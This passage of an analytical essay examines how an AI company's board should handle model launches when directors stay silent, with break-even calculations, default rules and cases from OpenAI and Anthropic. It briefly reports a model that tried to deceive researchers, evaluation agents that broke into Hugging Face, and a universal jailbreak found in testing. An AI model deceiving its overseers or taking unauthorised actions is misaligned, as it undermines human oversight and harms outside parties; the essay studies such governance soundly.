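|---|---|---|---|---|
| The review is certain to catch the problem, and recall is useless | 1 | 0 | 5 | About 1% |
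| The review catches half of all problems | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | About 2% |
| Recall avoids 80% of the loss | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | About 4.8% |
| The review catches half, and recall avoids 80% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | About 9% |
| The board stays silent for 60 days | 1 | 0 | 60 | About 11% |

A director who thinks there is a 2% chance that the model is unsafe should want to wait in the first case and launch in the last. The length of the hold matters as much as its daily cost, and a plain hold has no maximum length.

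If *k* is zero, no value of *p* below certainty justifies waiting. Under this test, a hold during which nobody learns anything is therefore worse than a launch, however dangerous the model is. This counterintuitive result follows from the assumption that the company will eventually launch the model anyway. Information can also arrive without a review, as it did while Frances Kelsey was holding up thalidomide.

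The test treats *L* as one number, but the possible losses vary enormously. If 99 of every 100 unsafe models cost $1 billion each and the other costs $1 trillion, the average loss is about $11 billion, nearly all of it from the one disaster. A board that looked only at typical accidents would set *L* about ten times too low.

It also doesn't account for the company bearing much of the cost of delay while outsiders bear most of the harm. If the company expected to pay for only 5% of a $10 billion loss, its own break-even point would be about 17% instead of 1%. Managers who did the sum honestly for their shareholders could therefore launch a model that the public would want them to hold back.

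A review can also wrongly refuse a safe model. If this happens to one safe model in ten, and each mistake delays the launch by another 30 days, the expected cost of holding a safe model rises by $60 million, and the break-even point in the first case rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

Nobody can estimate *p* precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%, so the test is more useful for finding out what a disagreement is about. Two directors who both put *p* at 3% may still disagree because one thinks the company could recall the model in time.

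### What a few more days of testing would find

*k* and *d* are linked, because a longer review usually finds more. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that outside testers who get one to three weeks can often identify only obvious weaknesses. They can use existing tests, but they usually lack time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got one week.

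Some testers have had even less time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists access times from the companies' system cards. miclchen used an AI model to collect them and checked only some of the entries. The list shows three working days for the UK's AI Security Institute to test Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

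Testing time has risen as well as fallen. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites a Financial Times report that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for OpenAI's o3. The o3 system card, as miclchen quotes it, lists 15 days for the evaluator METR's work, and METR later spent three weeks on GPT-5. Even so, five more working days would have nearly tripled the UK institute's time with Opus 4.6 but left it with less than half of what the European code recommends.

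Suppose a five-day hold catches 20% of the problems that earlier tests missed, and a 28-day hold (20 business days) catches 80%. With the same $10 billion and $20 million, and no recall, the short hold breaks even when *p* is about 4.8% and the long one when *p* is about 6.5%. If *p* is 5.5%, only the short hold is worth having. If *p* is 10%, both are, but the long one is worth far more. A company therefore needs some idea of how risky the model is to choose a sensible length for the hold. *Expanding External Access* also mentions that engineers may change the model so much during a long hold that the tests no longer apply to the released version.

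A short hold is much more valuable when testers have something specific to check. In April 2026 the UK institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak (a method that gets around a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests) for GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before launch, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A hold of a few days for that test would probably have had a high *k*, because the testers already knew what to check.

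Reviewers based inside the company could also raise *k* without lengthening the wait. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that evaluators permanently based at a developer can investigate an incident or a system change without first negotiating access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed to hosting such a team, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of internal risk staff. The team could start studying the model well before day 10 and use the five days of board silence to finish its work.

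### How much a recall can undo

In June 2026, the government's order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. In a statement the same day, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said it had to disable both models "abruptly" for all customers. So once a company decides to act, *r* depends very little on how long the shutdown takes.

The share of harm that a recall avoids, *r*, depends much more on how long the company takes to notice the harm. If the harm builds up evenly over 30 days and the company shuts the model down after six days, the recall avoids 80% of it. If attackers do nearly all their damage in the first weekend, the same shutdown avoids almost none of it. Once outsiders have copied the weights, *r* is close to zero. In June the government told Anthropic to act, so the company did not have to notice a problem itself.

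Recall also has a cost that the break-even test omits. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, so most users had been without the models for 19 days. At $20 million a day, that would be $380 million, nearly four times the cost of a five-day hold before launch. Those users had also started to rely on the models, which makes an interruption worse for them than a late start. A company that counts on recall to make deemed approval safe should include in the test the cost of recalls that turn out to be unnecessary.

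### Two fallible screens

The break-even test covers one launch. To see what a default does over many launches, we can treat management and the board as two fallible screens. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways organisations combine such judgments. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if each level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one unit can approve it alone. A hierarchy lets through fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also turns down more good ones.

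A board with an approval right makes the company a hierarchy. Suppose management and the board judge each model independently, and each approves 20% of bad models and 90% of good ones. If the board always acts, a model needs both approvals, so the company releases 4% of bad models (20% of 20%) and 81% of good ones (90% of 90%).

Suppose the board is silent 30% of the time, whether the model is good or bad. Under deemed approval, a bad model that management has passed launches if the board is silent (30%) or if it answers and wrongly approves the model (70% × 20% = 14%), for a total of 44%. Management passes 20% of bad models, so 8.8% of all bad models launch. Under deemed rejection, a bad model launches only if the board wrongly approves it, so 2.8% of all bad models launch (14% × 20%). The table also gives the results for good models.

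| Arrangement | Bad models released | Good models released |
|---|---|---|
| Management decides alone | 20% | 90% |
| The board always answers | 4% | 81% |
| Deemed approval, board silent 30% of the time | 8.8% | 83.7% |
| Deemed rejection, board silent 30% of the time | 2.8% | 56.7% |
| Hold, and the board answers later | 4% | 81%, nearly a third of them late |

Deemed approval releases more than three times as many bad models as deemed rejection, but deemed rejection blocks about a third of the good models that deemed approval would have released. The hold gives the same result as an attentive board, only later, provided the board eventually answers and judges as well as it would have on time.

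Deemed approval and deemed rejection differ only in how they treat models that management passed and the board ignored, which are 6% of all bad models and 27% of all good ones. A company choosing between these defaults should therefore ask how reliable its management is and how often its directors fail to reply. The board's skill doesn't affect this choice, but it matters for a hold, because the board still decides.

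Which default is better also depends on how many models are bad. Suppose management considers 1,000 models and 50 are bad. Deemed rejection stops three more bad models than deemed approval does, but it also blocks about 257 good ones. If management resubmits the good models and they launch five days late, the delay costs about $26 billion at the earlier prices, which is less than the $30 billion the three bad models would have cost. If management never resubmitted the good models, deemed rejection would be much worse than deemed approval.

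The *p* in the break-even test should be the share of bad models among those waiting for the board. In this example, 5% of the models were bad at the start, but management caught most of them, so *p* is only about 1.2%. A director should use 5% only if management's tests are worthless.

The real share of bad models is unknown. Gangwar reports that OpenAI released or was preparing four models in September 2026 and dropped one, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed to follow instructions in tests and tried to deceive researchers. If a quarter of all models were bad, about 7% of those that management passed would be bad. But four models are a tiny sample, and a model can fall short of a company's safety standard without being likely to cause a $10 billion loss.

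The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that directors judge independently of management. They read a file that management wrote, so if management has overlooked a danger or left out a test, the directors will probably miss it too. In the extreme case, the board approves every bad model that management has approved. The company then releases 20% of bad models even if every director replies on time, and a hold only delays the launch.

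Absences can also make a board stricter without anyone deciding that it should be, if the number of yes votes required stays fixed. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines how much agreement a committee should require, given the two kinds of error and the cost of more evaluation. If each of the seven directors judged independently with the skill assumed above, a rule requiring four yes votes would pass about 3% of bad models and almost all good ones. With only four directors present, all four would have to vote yes, and the board would pass 0.2% of bad models but only 66% of good ones.

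### Who gains from silence

So far we have assumed that directors are silent 30% of the time under every rule, but in practice the rule changes how people behave. Ayres and Gertner made a similar point about contracts in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). When a contract doesn't cover something, courts often apply the term that most parties would have wanted. Ayres and Gertner argued that it can be better to apply a term that the better-informed party dislikes, which they called a penalty default. That party then has to reveal what it knows to get a different term.

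One of their examples is the English case of *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A mill stood idle with a broken crankshaft, and a carrier was late delivering the shaft to the engineers who were to make a new one. The court refused to award the mill its lost profits, because the carrier could not have foreseen them. A miller who wants more protection now has to tell the carrier beforehand what a delay would cost, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

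Management usually knows more about a new AI model than the board does. Under deemed approval, the launch goes ahead if the board stays silent, so management has little reason to make the file short and clear or to send it in a quiet week. Under a hold or deemed rejection, management needs the board to act before it can launch, so it will phone directors, summarise the results and offer to answer questions at the weekend. This is a good argument against deemed approval even if management is never dishonest.

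However, a hold does not force management to reveal bad news. It gives management a reason to tell the board more, but not necessarily to disclose problems, because a reassuring file is more likely to get quick approval than an alarming one. The miller in *Hadley* gets better protection by disclosing the awkward fact, whereas a manager who discloses a bad test result may lose the launch. The company therefore still needs rules on what the file must contain.

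The incentives are reversed for directors, who have doubts that management doesn't know about. A director who wants to stop a launch has to speak up under deemed approval but can stay quiet under a hold or deemed rejection, which is how silent refusals arise. Each default therefore pushes one side to share what it knows and lets the other stay quiet. Management's information probably matters more, because directors can hardly form useful doubts without it.

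### What silence reveals about the risk

The directors' silence can be evidence about a model, depending on why they were silent. If they are equally likely to miss the deadline for good and bad models, their silence is not evidence either way, and the 1.2% from the earlier example does not change.

Suppose instead that directors hesitate over doubtful files, and so stay silent on 50% of bad models and 30% of good ones. After ten days of silence, the chance that the model is bad rises to about 1.9%. If directors who see a danger usually object at once, and stay silent on only 10% of bad models, the chance falls to about 0.4%. Since the break-even point is 1%, the company should hold the model in the first case and launch it in the second.

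The default partly determines what silence means when directors have read the file. Under deemed approval, directors who see a danger have to object, so silence is mildly good news about the model. Under a hold or deemed rejection, directors who like the model have to say so, and silence is mildly bad news. Each default therefore looks better than it otherwise would, because silence is weak evidence for the outcome that default produces.

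This reasoning fails if nobody has opened the file, which is perhaps the most common reason for a board's silence. It also fails if management times its submissions around the board's schedule. If a manager sends weak files during the holidays and strong ones in ordinary weeks, silence becomes a sign of danger under deemed approval too. A record of who opened the file would help with neglect but not with timing.

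### If rivals launch anyway

The most serious argument against holding a model is that competitors will not wait. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model next week, the careful company loses customers and influence without protecting the public.

Something like this has happened. In April 2026 Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model from the public because of what it could do in cyberattacks. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5 to everyone, relying on safeguards to keep the dangerous abilities from ordinary users. Transformer judged the two models similarly capable, with GPT-5.5 perhaps slightly behind.

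In the break-even test, a rival's launch lowers *L*, because only the additional harm counts. If 90% of a $10 billion loss would happen anyway, *L* is $1 billion and the break-even point rises from 1% to about 9%. But management is likely to overestimate that share. A second dangerous model gives attackers another set of safeguards to try, and if the danger is that the model itself takes unauthorised actions, the harm it does is additional to any harm from a rival's model. Every company can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all do, none will wait. The Decoder reports that OpenAI shortened its tests to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, so competition may also raise *p*.

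Rivals also don't always press ahead. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it had already paused the training of its most advanced models, and its chief executive had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The cancelled launch and the paused training were presumably expensive, while calling for a slowdown costs little.

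The release pace gives a rough idea of how much a few days matter. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) measured how often leading developers improve on their results in standard tests. The companies' median gaps between improvements ranged from about 2.6 to 4.75 months, with OpenAI and Anthropic the fastest. Five days is about 6% of the shortest gap and 3% to 4% of the longest. Sixty days is most of the shortest gap, so a company whose board is silent for that long could miss nearly a whole round of competition. In April, the Chinese developer DeepSeek put its own V4 model three to six months behind the leading models.

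OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it was slowing work on the model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and it released the model in early September. At release, Astra scored 61 on an index of general ability, level with OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Willison, 2026). It also trailed a new model from Meta. Launching a few weeks earlier would not have improved Astra's score, though it might have faced less competition in its first weeks. OpenAI is also unlikely to have launched on 7 August even without the slowdown, so the delay was probably shorter than the four weeks between the two dates.

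The argument is stronger for models that speed up research. Fortune (2026) reports that for each day OpenAI's researchers work, its AI agents add over three days' worth of research. A hold that stopped staff from using a new model could therefore delay later models. A hold on only the public launch would avoid that delay because staff could keep using the model internally, but any danger from internal use would remain.

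### If the new model is the safer one

A hold is harder to defend when the new model fixes a fault in the old one. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, so customers waiting for Astra were using a more vulnerable model. The resulting harm can be added to *c*, the cost of delay. If launching the new model would prevent $50 million of harm a day, *c* rises from $20 million to $70 million and the break-even point rises from 1% to about 3.4%. If it would prevent $1 billion of harm a day, the break-even point is about 34%, and the company should launch unless it has strong reasons to distrust the new model.

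People make a similar argument about defensive tools. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's view that models good at hacking should help defenders close security holes before attackers find them. Defenders can lose out when a company holds back such a model. In April, the American cybersecurity agency CISA reportedly had no access to Mythos, and central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States worried about being left behind.

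But defenders only need access for themselves, and a public launch would give attackers the same model on the same day. A staged release, such as the one The Next Web (2026) described for Astra, can start with the defenders. The argument therefore works well against a default that blocks all access, but it only weakly supports launching the model publicly when the board does not act.

### If executives lose patience with the board

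Executives may also respond to long holds by weakening the board. Directors who block a launch by not turning up have no reasons to defend, unlike directors who refuse it, so a chief executive who has lost two months of sales can plausibly ask for the board's approval right to be removed. On this view, a strict default protects the public for only one or two launches before it is removed.

The public evidence for this is thin. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back as chief executive within days, according to a photo caption in The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. This shows that a chief executive can outlast a board, but those directors had acted deliberately, and the dispute was not about a board's failure to vote. By contrast, Kolter testified that the company had not pushed back when the safety committee delayed models, but the committee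 had responded in those cases.

Deemed approval would not protect the board's influence either. Executives would have no reason to abolish the approval right, because they could launch whenever the directors stayed silent. Directors who saw launches go ahead without them might also stop reading the files.

Executives do accept some holds. OpenAI's staff cannot use Astra or similar models internally until the models have gone through what the company calls a "blocking alignment evaluation". Staff can see that somebody is working on the evaluation, and they get a test result at the end. If they were waiting on a board that did not act, they would not know when the wait would end or whether anyone had started reviewing the launch.

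## A rule for silent boards, tested on hard cases

The leading AI companies' published rules leave most of these questions open. The rule proposed here answers them for the company with seven directors. It combines elements of the laws and practices described so far, and no company is known to use it. A company could reasonably change the rule's numbers, such as the ten days or the four confirmations.

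### Which launches need a vote

Under the rule, a launch is any step that gives a new group of people access to a model, gives the model new tools, or weakens its safeguards. This includes a release by a business partner and use by employees outside the team that tests the model. The default depends on the type of launch.

| Type of launch | If the board does not act | What management must show |
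|---|---|---|
| Minor update | Deemed approval after five working days, unless a director objects | Same users, tools and safeguards, and test results close to those of the last version the board voted on |
| Safety fix for a public model | It goes out once one independent director has read the file and agreed | The fix repairs a named fault, and a rerun of the main tests shows nothing worse |
| Everything else | Hold | A complete file and four votes |

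The last row covers any model that reaches a new danger threshold. GPT-6 Astra would have belonged there because OpenAI found that it could, with the right tools, discover unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Publishing a model's weights also requires a vote, even if the model did well in its tests, because publication can't be undone.

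Delaware law doesn't let a board act by silence, so the directors would have to set up the first row in advance by giving the chief executive conditional authority. New Hampshire's *Failure of Agency to Act* (N.H. Rev. Stat.) offers some useful wording. An application generally counts as approved if a state agency misses its deadline, unless the applicant has agreed in writing to give the agency more time. The applicant must still obey all other laws, and the agency must, on request, confirm the approval in writing within 14 days. The company's secretary could issue a similar confirmation on the day of the launch, stating that no director had objected.

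A safety fix needs a faster route because customers are using the faulty model in the meantime. If the fix only switches off a tool or blocks more requests, the company can make it immediately and tell the board afterwards. A retrained model needs the director's agreement first.

### What the file contains and who signs it

The file, which starts with a two-page summary, identifies the exact version of the model, who will get it and who already has it. It also contains all test results, including failed and unfinished tests, and the outside testers' reports in their own words.

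The file also lists safety incidents, even those that staff thought harmless. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. Agents from that evaluation later broke into Hugging Face. A director who had seen the June incident in such a file could at least have asked about it.

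If management relies on another body's approval or on a lawyer's opinion, the file must contain the document itself. The chief executive's account of what the lawyer said isn't enough.

A senior safety officer, whom only the board can dismiss, certifies that the file is complete. The chief executive signs a separate statement that management has left out nothing important. The officer does not certify that the model is safe, since that would turn the board's decision into a formality.

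Directors declare their conflicts of interest when the file arrives, so that the board does not discover on day 10 that two of them must step aside. Such conflicts are a realistic concern. Not For Private Gain points out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both OpenAI boards after the restructuring, run companies that are OpenAI customers.

### When the clock starts and pauses

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, an incomplete notice is "not deemed filed". This clause is a good model for deciding when the directors' review period starts. A company that copied it would prevent management from using up that period with an incomplete notice.

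The memorandum doesn't settle who decides whether a notice is complete, though. Its demand for "all material facts" is open-ended, so a reluctant reviewer could probably always find another one missing. The proposed rule therefore uses a fixed list of contents. The board's secretary checks the file against the list within one working day, and if something is missing, the clock does not start until management supplies it.

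The time limit is in working days. As in the memorandum, a file that arrives after 5 p.m. or on a weekend or holiday counts as arriving on the next working day.

Whether directors must confirm receipt depends on the default. For a minor update, the five days start only when four directors have confirmed that they received the file, because the update will go out if the board stays silent. An unopened email is not enough, even though it may count as delivered under Delaware law. For a launch that needs a vote, the clock starts without any confirmations. Otherwise, directors could keep the launch blocked and delay the reminders and the emergency meeting by not confirming.

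A director may pause the clock by asking for missing information. Judging by Kolter's testimony, OpenAI's safety committee already does this informally. Under the rule, the directors get one pause per file and must combine their questions in a single list. The clock resumes when management answers them. A second pause requires two directors, one of whom must name the danger that the missing information concerns.

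### From reminders to an emergency meeting

On day 0, the secretary schedules a video meeting for day 8. The board can act by email alone only if all seven directors consent. On days 5 and 7, the secretary phones anyone who has not opened the file.

If the board has not decided by day 10, the chair must call an emergency meeting to be held by day 13. If that meeting lacks a quorum, a standby committee of three independent directors may act. The board appoints the committee's members in advance, with the other independent directors as alternates. If all three members agree, they can approve a restricted release to named organisations whose access the company can cut off, but not a public launch or the publication of weights. The chair acting alone can only hold a launch or take a model offline.

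The standby committee has no power if the board meets and ties. In that case, the directors have considered the launch and failed to agree, and the three on the committee should not be able to override the others. After 30 working days without a decision, management must update the test results before anyone votes.

The minutes record who opened the file, who attended, how each director voted and every pause. Within 30 days of a launch, the company publishes which default applied and whether the directors voted. It also publishes the number of launches the board refused or delayed, without naming unreleased models. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI for similar information about its safety committee. A drawback of publication is that rivals might guess from a delay that a model had failed a test. The company can leave out details that would help attackers.

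### Thirty-two days with the seven directors

Suppose management wants to launch a model that has reached a new danger threshold. Management sends the board the file on a Friday evening and plans to launch two weeks later.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday, 6 p.m. | The file arrives after 5 p.m., so it counts as arriving on Monday |
| Monday | The secretary finds that an outside tester's report is missing, and the clock does not start |
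| Tuesday, day 0 | Management supplies the report, the clock starts, and the secretary schedules a meeting for day 8 |
| Friday, day 3 | A director asks for a cyberattack test on the final version, which pauses the clock |
| The next Tuesday | The result arrives, so Wednesday is day 4 |
| Days 5 and 7 | The secretary phones the four directors who have not opened the file |
| Day 8 | Three directors attend, one short of a quorum |
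| Day 10 | The deadline passes, the launch stays on hold, and the chair calls an emergency meeting |
| Day 13 | The same three directors attend |
| Day 14 | Sitting as the standby committee, they let 20 security firms use the model |
| Day 18 | Five directors meet and approve the public launch by four votes to one |

The public launch is 18 days late, coming 32 calendar days after management sent the file. At the $20 million a day assumed earlier, the delay costs $360 million. Six of the 18 days are management's fault, because the file lacked a report and a test. The other 12 days, or $240 million, result from the directors' absence.

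That is a large loss if the model was safe all along, and the four missing directors did nothing useful with the time. But the company learned the result of the cyberattack test, and the security firms had the model several days before the public did.

For a minor update, the same absence would have caused a delay. If only three directors confirm receipt, the five days never start, so a harmless update waits as long as a dangerous model. The alternative is to release the update when most of the board may not know it exists.

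### When the board did not hear about a launch

A board can't answer a request that management never sends. Former OpenAI directors say this happened with ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner repeated the claim under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Daily Journal). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Tasha McCauley, also on the board at the time, gave a similar account.

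Asked about Toner's criticisms, including the one about ChatGPT, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said, "I disagree with her recollection of events", as SecurityWeek reports. In an interview quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, he described ChatGPT as a low-key research release and said OpenAI had not expected what followed. The post's interpretation is that the launch had not seemed important enough to report to the board.

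The former directors are not neutral. Toner and McCauley lost their seats after trying to remove Altman, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Still, their accounts agree with each other and are compatible with Altman's second explanation, which is reasonable because few people foresaw ChatGPT's success.

The proposed rule would have required a vote on ChatGPT, even if everyone at OpenAI thought the launch minor, because it gave the general public access to a chatbot. To make the rule hard to ignore, the company's release system could block any launch for which the secretary has made no entry. An executive could still order engineers to bypass the block, but the engineers would know they were breaking a rule.

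### Which versions of GPT-4 needed a safety review

Some of the disputes at OpenAI concerned a separate safety board, which included Microsoft representatives and reviewed models before release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that this joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The proposed rule would have required all three approvals to be on file, and the secretary would have found two missing.

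Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the safety board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that the model was not a huge risk but that the company needed to set strong precedents for more powerful ones. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also reports that OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company.

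The rule is weak when a partner releases the model. It formally covers such releases, but OpenAI's release system cannot block a model that Microsoft runs on its own computers. Only a contract could prevent such a release, and the partner would have to agree to wait for a board on which it might have no seat.

The third dispute is about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review at all. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, testified that Altman had said the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether Altman's statement was true, she answered "no". *OpenAI #12*, by the commentator thezvi, summarises Hagey's reporting that the model was GPT-4 Turbo and that the company's top lawyer denied giving that advice. thezvi thinks skipping the review was "not crazy" and objects mainly to the alleged misstatement about the lawyers.

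Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none, Piedmont Exedra reports. Asked under cross-examination about misleading people in business, Altman replied, "I do not think so", according to DW. This general denial does not address the lawyers' advice. OpenAI's later leaders have also said that an outside law firm found that the old board had not removed Altman over product safety.

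The judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The claims were about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, so the dismissal does not show whose account of the reviews is right. The rule would have made the GPT-4 Turbo dispute much easier to settle, because people could have checked the file for the lawyer's opinion.

### A major model labelled an update

Version numbers are a poor guide to danger. GPT-5.3-Codex sounds like a small step from its predecessor. Fortune (2026) reported in February that it was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking a California law by launching the model without safeguards required by the company's own framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disputed that the framework required the safeguards in that case.

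The same problem can affect the board's powers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's safety committee as having the final say over releases of new models, including Astra. If that is accurate, whoever decides whether a model is "new" can remove it from the committee's authority.

The proposed rule classifies an update by its test results, not its name. It compares each update with the last version the board voted on, because management could otherwise avoid a vote by dividing a large change into small ones. Suppose an update counts as minor if it scores at most 5% higher on tests of dangerous abilities. If the company compared each update with the one before, ten updates that each added 4% would all count as minor, although the last would score about 48% higher than the original. Compared with the original, the second update already scores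 about 8% higher and needs a vote.

Any director can also object to the label, and the update then waits for a vote. This could slow the company considerably. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's safety committee in September 2026, believes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director with that view could sincerely object to every update. Each objection would delay the update only until the next meeting if the board had a quorum, but much longer if it didn't.

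The rule fails if management mislabels a model, the safety officer accepts the label and no director reads the file. Four directors can confirm receipt of the file without opening it, and the model launches five days later. To close this gap, a company could require an outside tester to confirm the label, but that would add days and expense to every small update.

### A rival that launches tomorrow

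Suppose that on day 4 management learns that a rival will launch a similar model the next day. The rule has no exception for this, but the chair can call a meeting with 48 hours' notice, or sooner if every director agrees, and four directors can approve the launch as soon as they have read the file.

If too few directors can attend, the company waits, even if the rival's model is just as dangerous and most of the harm would happen anyway. The break-even test might favour launching in that case, so the rule works poorly here, because the company loses sales and gains very little safety. But an exception for competition would apply to nearly every launch, since the leading developers release models within weeks of one another. Most of the evidence about the rival's plans would also come from management.

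### A file that arrives before a holiday

Suppose the file for a minor update arrives at 4 p.m. on Wednesday 23 December 2026, and four directors confirm receipt that afternoon. The company closes the next day and reopens on Monday 4 January. Because the rule counts working days, the deadline is 8 January. If it counted calendar days, the update would be deemed approved on 28 December, probably before anyone had read the file.

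A launch that needs a vote would reach day 10 on 15 January, more than three weeks after the file arrived. Management can avoid most of this delay by sending the file earlier. The company also has to publish one calendar for everyone, because directors in different countries have different holidays and could otherwise disagree about the day count.

### A model that staff already use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, deals separately with research, internal deployment and external deployment. The proposed rule likewise treats votes on each separately, so a board that approves internal use has not approved a public launch. While a public launch is on hold, staff who already have access to the model keep it, but the company may not give access to more staff or connect the model to new tools.

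As a compromise, staff can keep using the model until the board decides, but the safety officer or any independent director can suspend internal use if new evidence of danger appears. Withdrawing the model from staff might stop the tests the board is waiting for and could slow other research. Leaving it in place means a dangerous model may keep running on the company's systems while the directors are on holiday.

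The rule does not cover a model that is still in training or testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an evaluation, so a vote on launches would not have stopped them. Part-time directors could not realistically vote on every training run or test, so the company needs separate rules that let staff stop dangerous work without a board vote.

### Directors who resign to block a launch

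If four of the seven directors resign to prevent a quorum, the launch stays on hold. Minor updates also stop, because four directors must confirm receipt and only three remain. The hold may be short, since Delaware law lets those three fill the empty seats without a quorum. They could appoint a fourth director who supports the launch and then approve it with four votes.

The bylaws could require every director to have the file for ten working days before voting. This would give a new director time to read it and stop the remaining three from bringing in someone to approve the launch the next morning. It would also delay a safe launch by at least two weeks. Directors who oppose a launch would do better to stay and vote against it, since four of them could defeat it.

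Departures can also change a board's balance without anyone planning it. thezvi notes that three of Altman's allies left OpenAI's board before the 2023 dispute and nobody replaced them, which reduced the board from nine members to six. A deadline for filling seats, perhaps 60 days, would make an unplanned deadlock less likely.

### A government window that closes first

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the US government early access to their models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The executive order of June 2026 provides for a similar voluntary window. Suppose the window closes on day 10 and neither the government nor the board has said anything. Management may be tempted to treat the end of the window as clearance.

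The rule does not treat silence from the government as approval, because the government may have found nothing or may not have finished its tests. The launch therefore stays on hold. If the government reports a problem on day 9, its report goes into the file, and a director can pause the clock even if the directors have already used their one pause. A drawback is that if engineers change the model during a long hold, the company may have to give the government the new version, and the second review could take another month.

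### A public model that may need to come down

A hold on launches does not affect a model that is already public. If the safety officer certifies evidence of a serious new danger, any independent director can take the model offline at once. If no director does so and the board has not decided within two working days, the company must withdraw the model or go back to an earlier version without that danger.

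Two business days may be too long, especially if the evidence arrives on a Friday and the deadline is Tuesday. The company could count calendar days for withdrawals, but then it would more often shut down a useful model over a weekend because of a false alarm. At the earlier price, each day of an unnecessary shutdown costs $20 million and harms customers who depend on the model. The company can reduce that harm by keeping an older version ready, if that version is no worse.

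The rule also depends heavily on the safety officer. An officer who misjudges the evidence, or who fears the chief executive despite being protected from dismissal, may not certify a danger, and the model then stays available while the board is silent. Letting outside testers certify dangers too would help, but the company would have to give them continued access to the model after launch.
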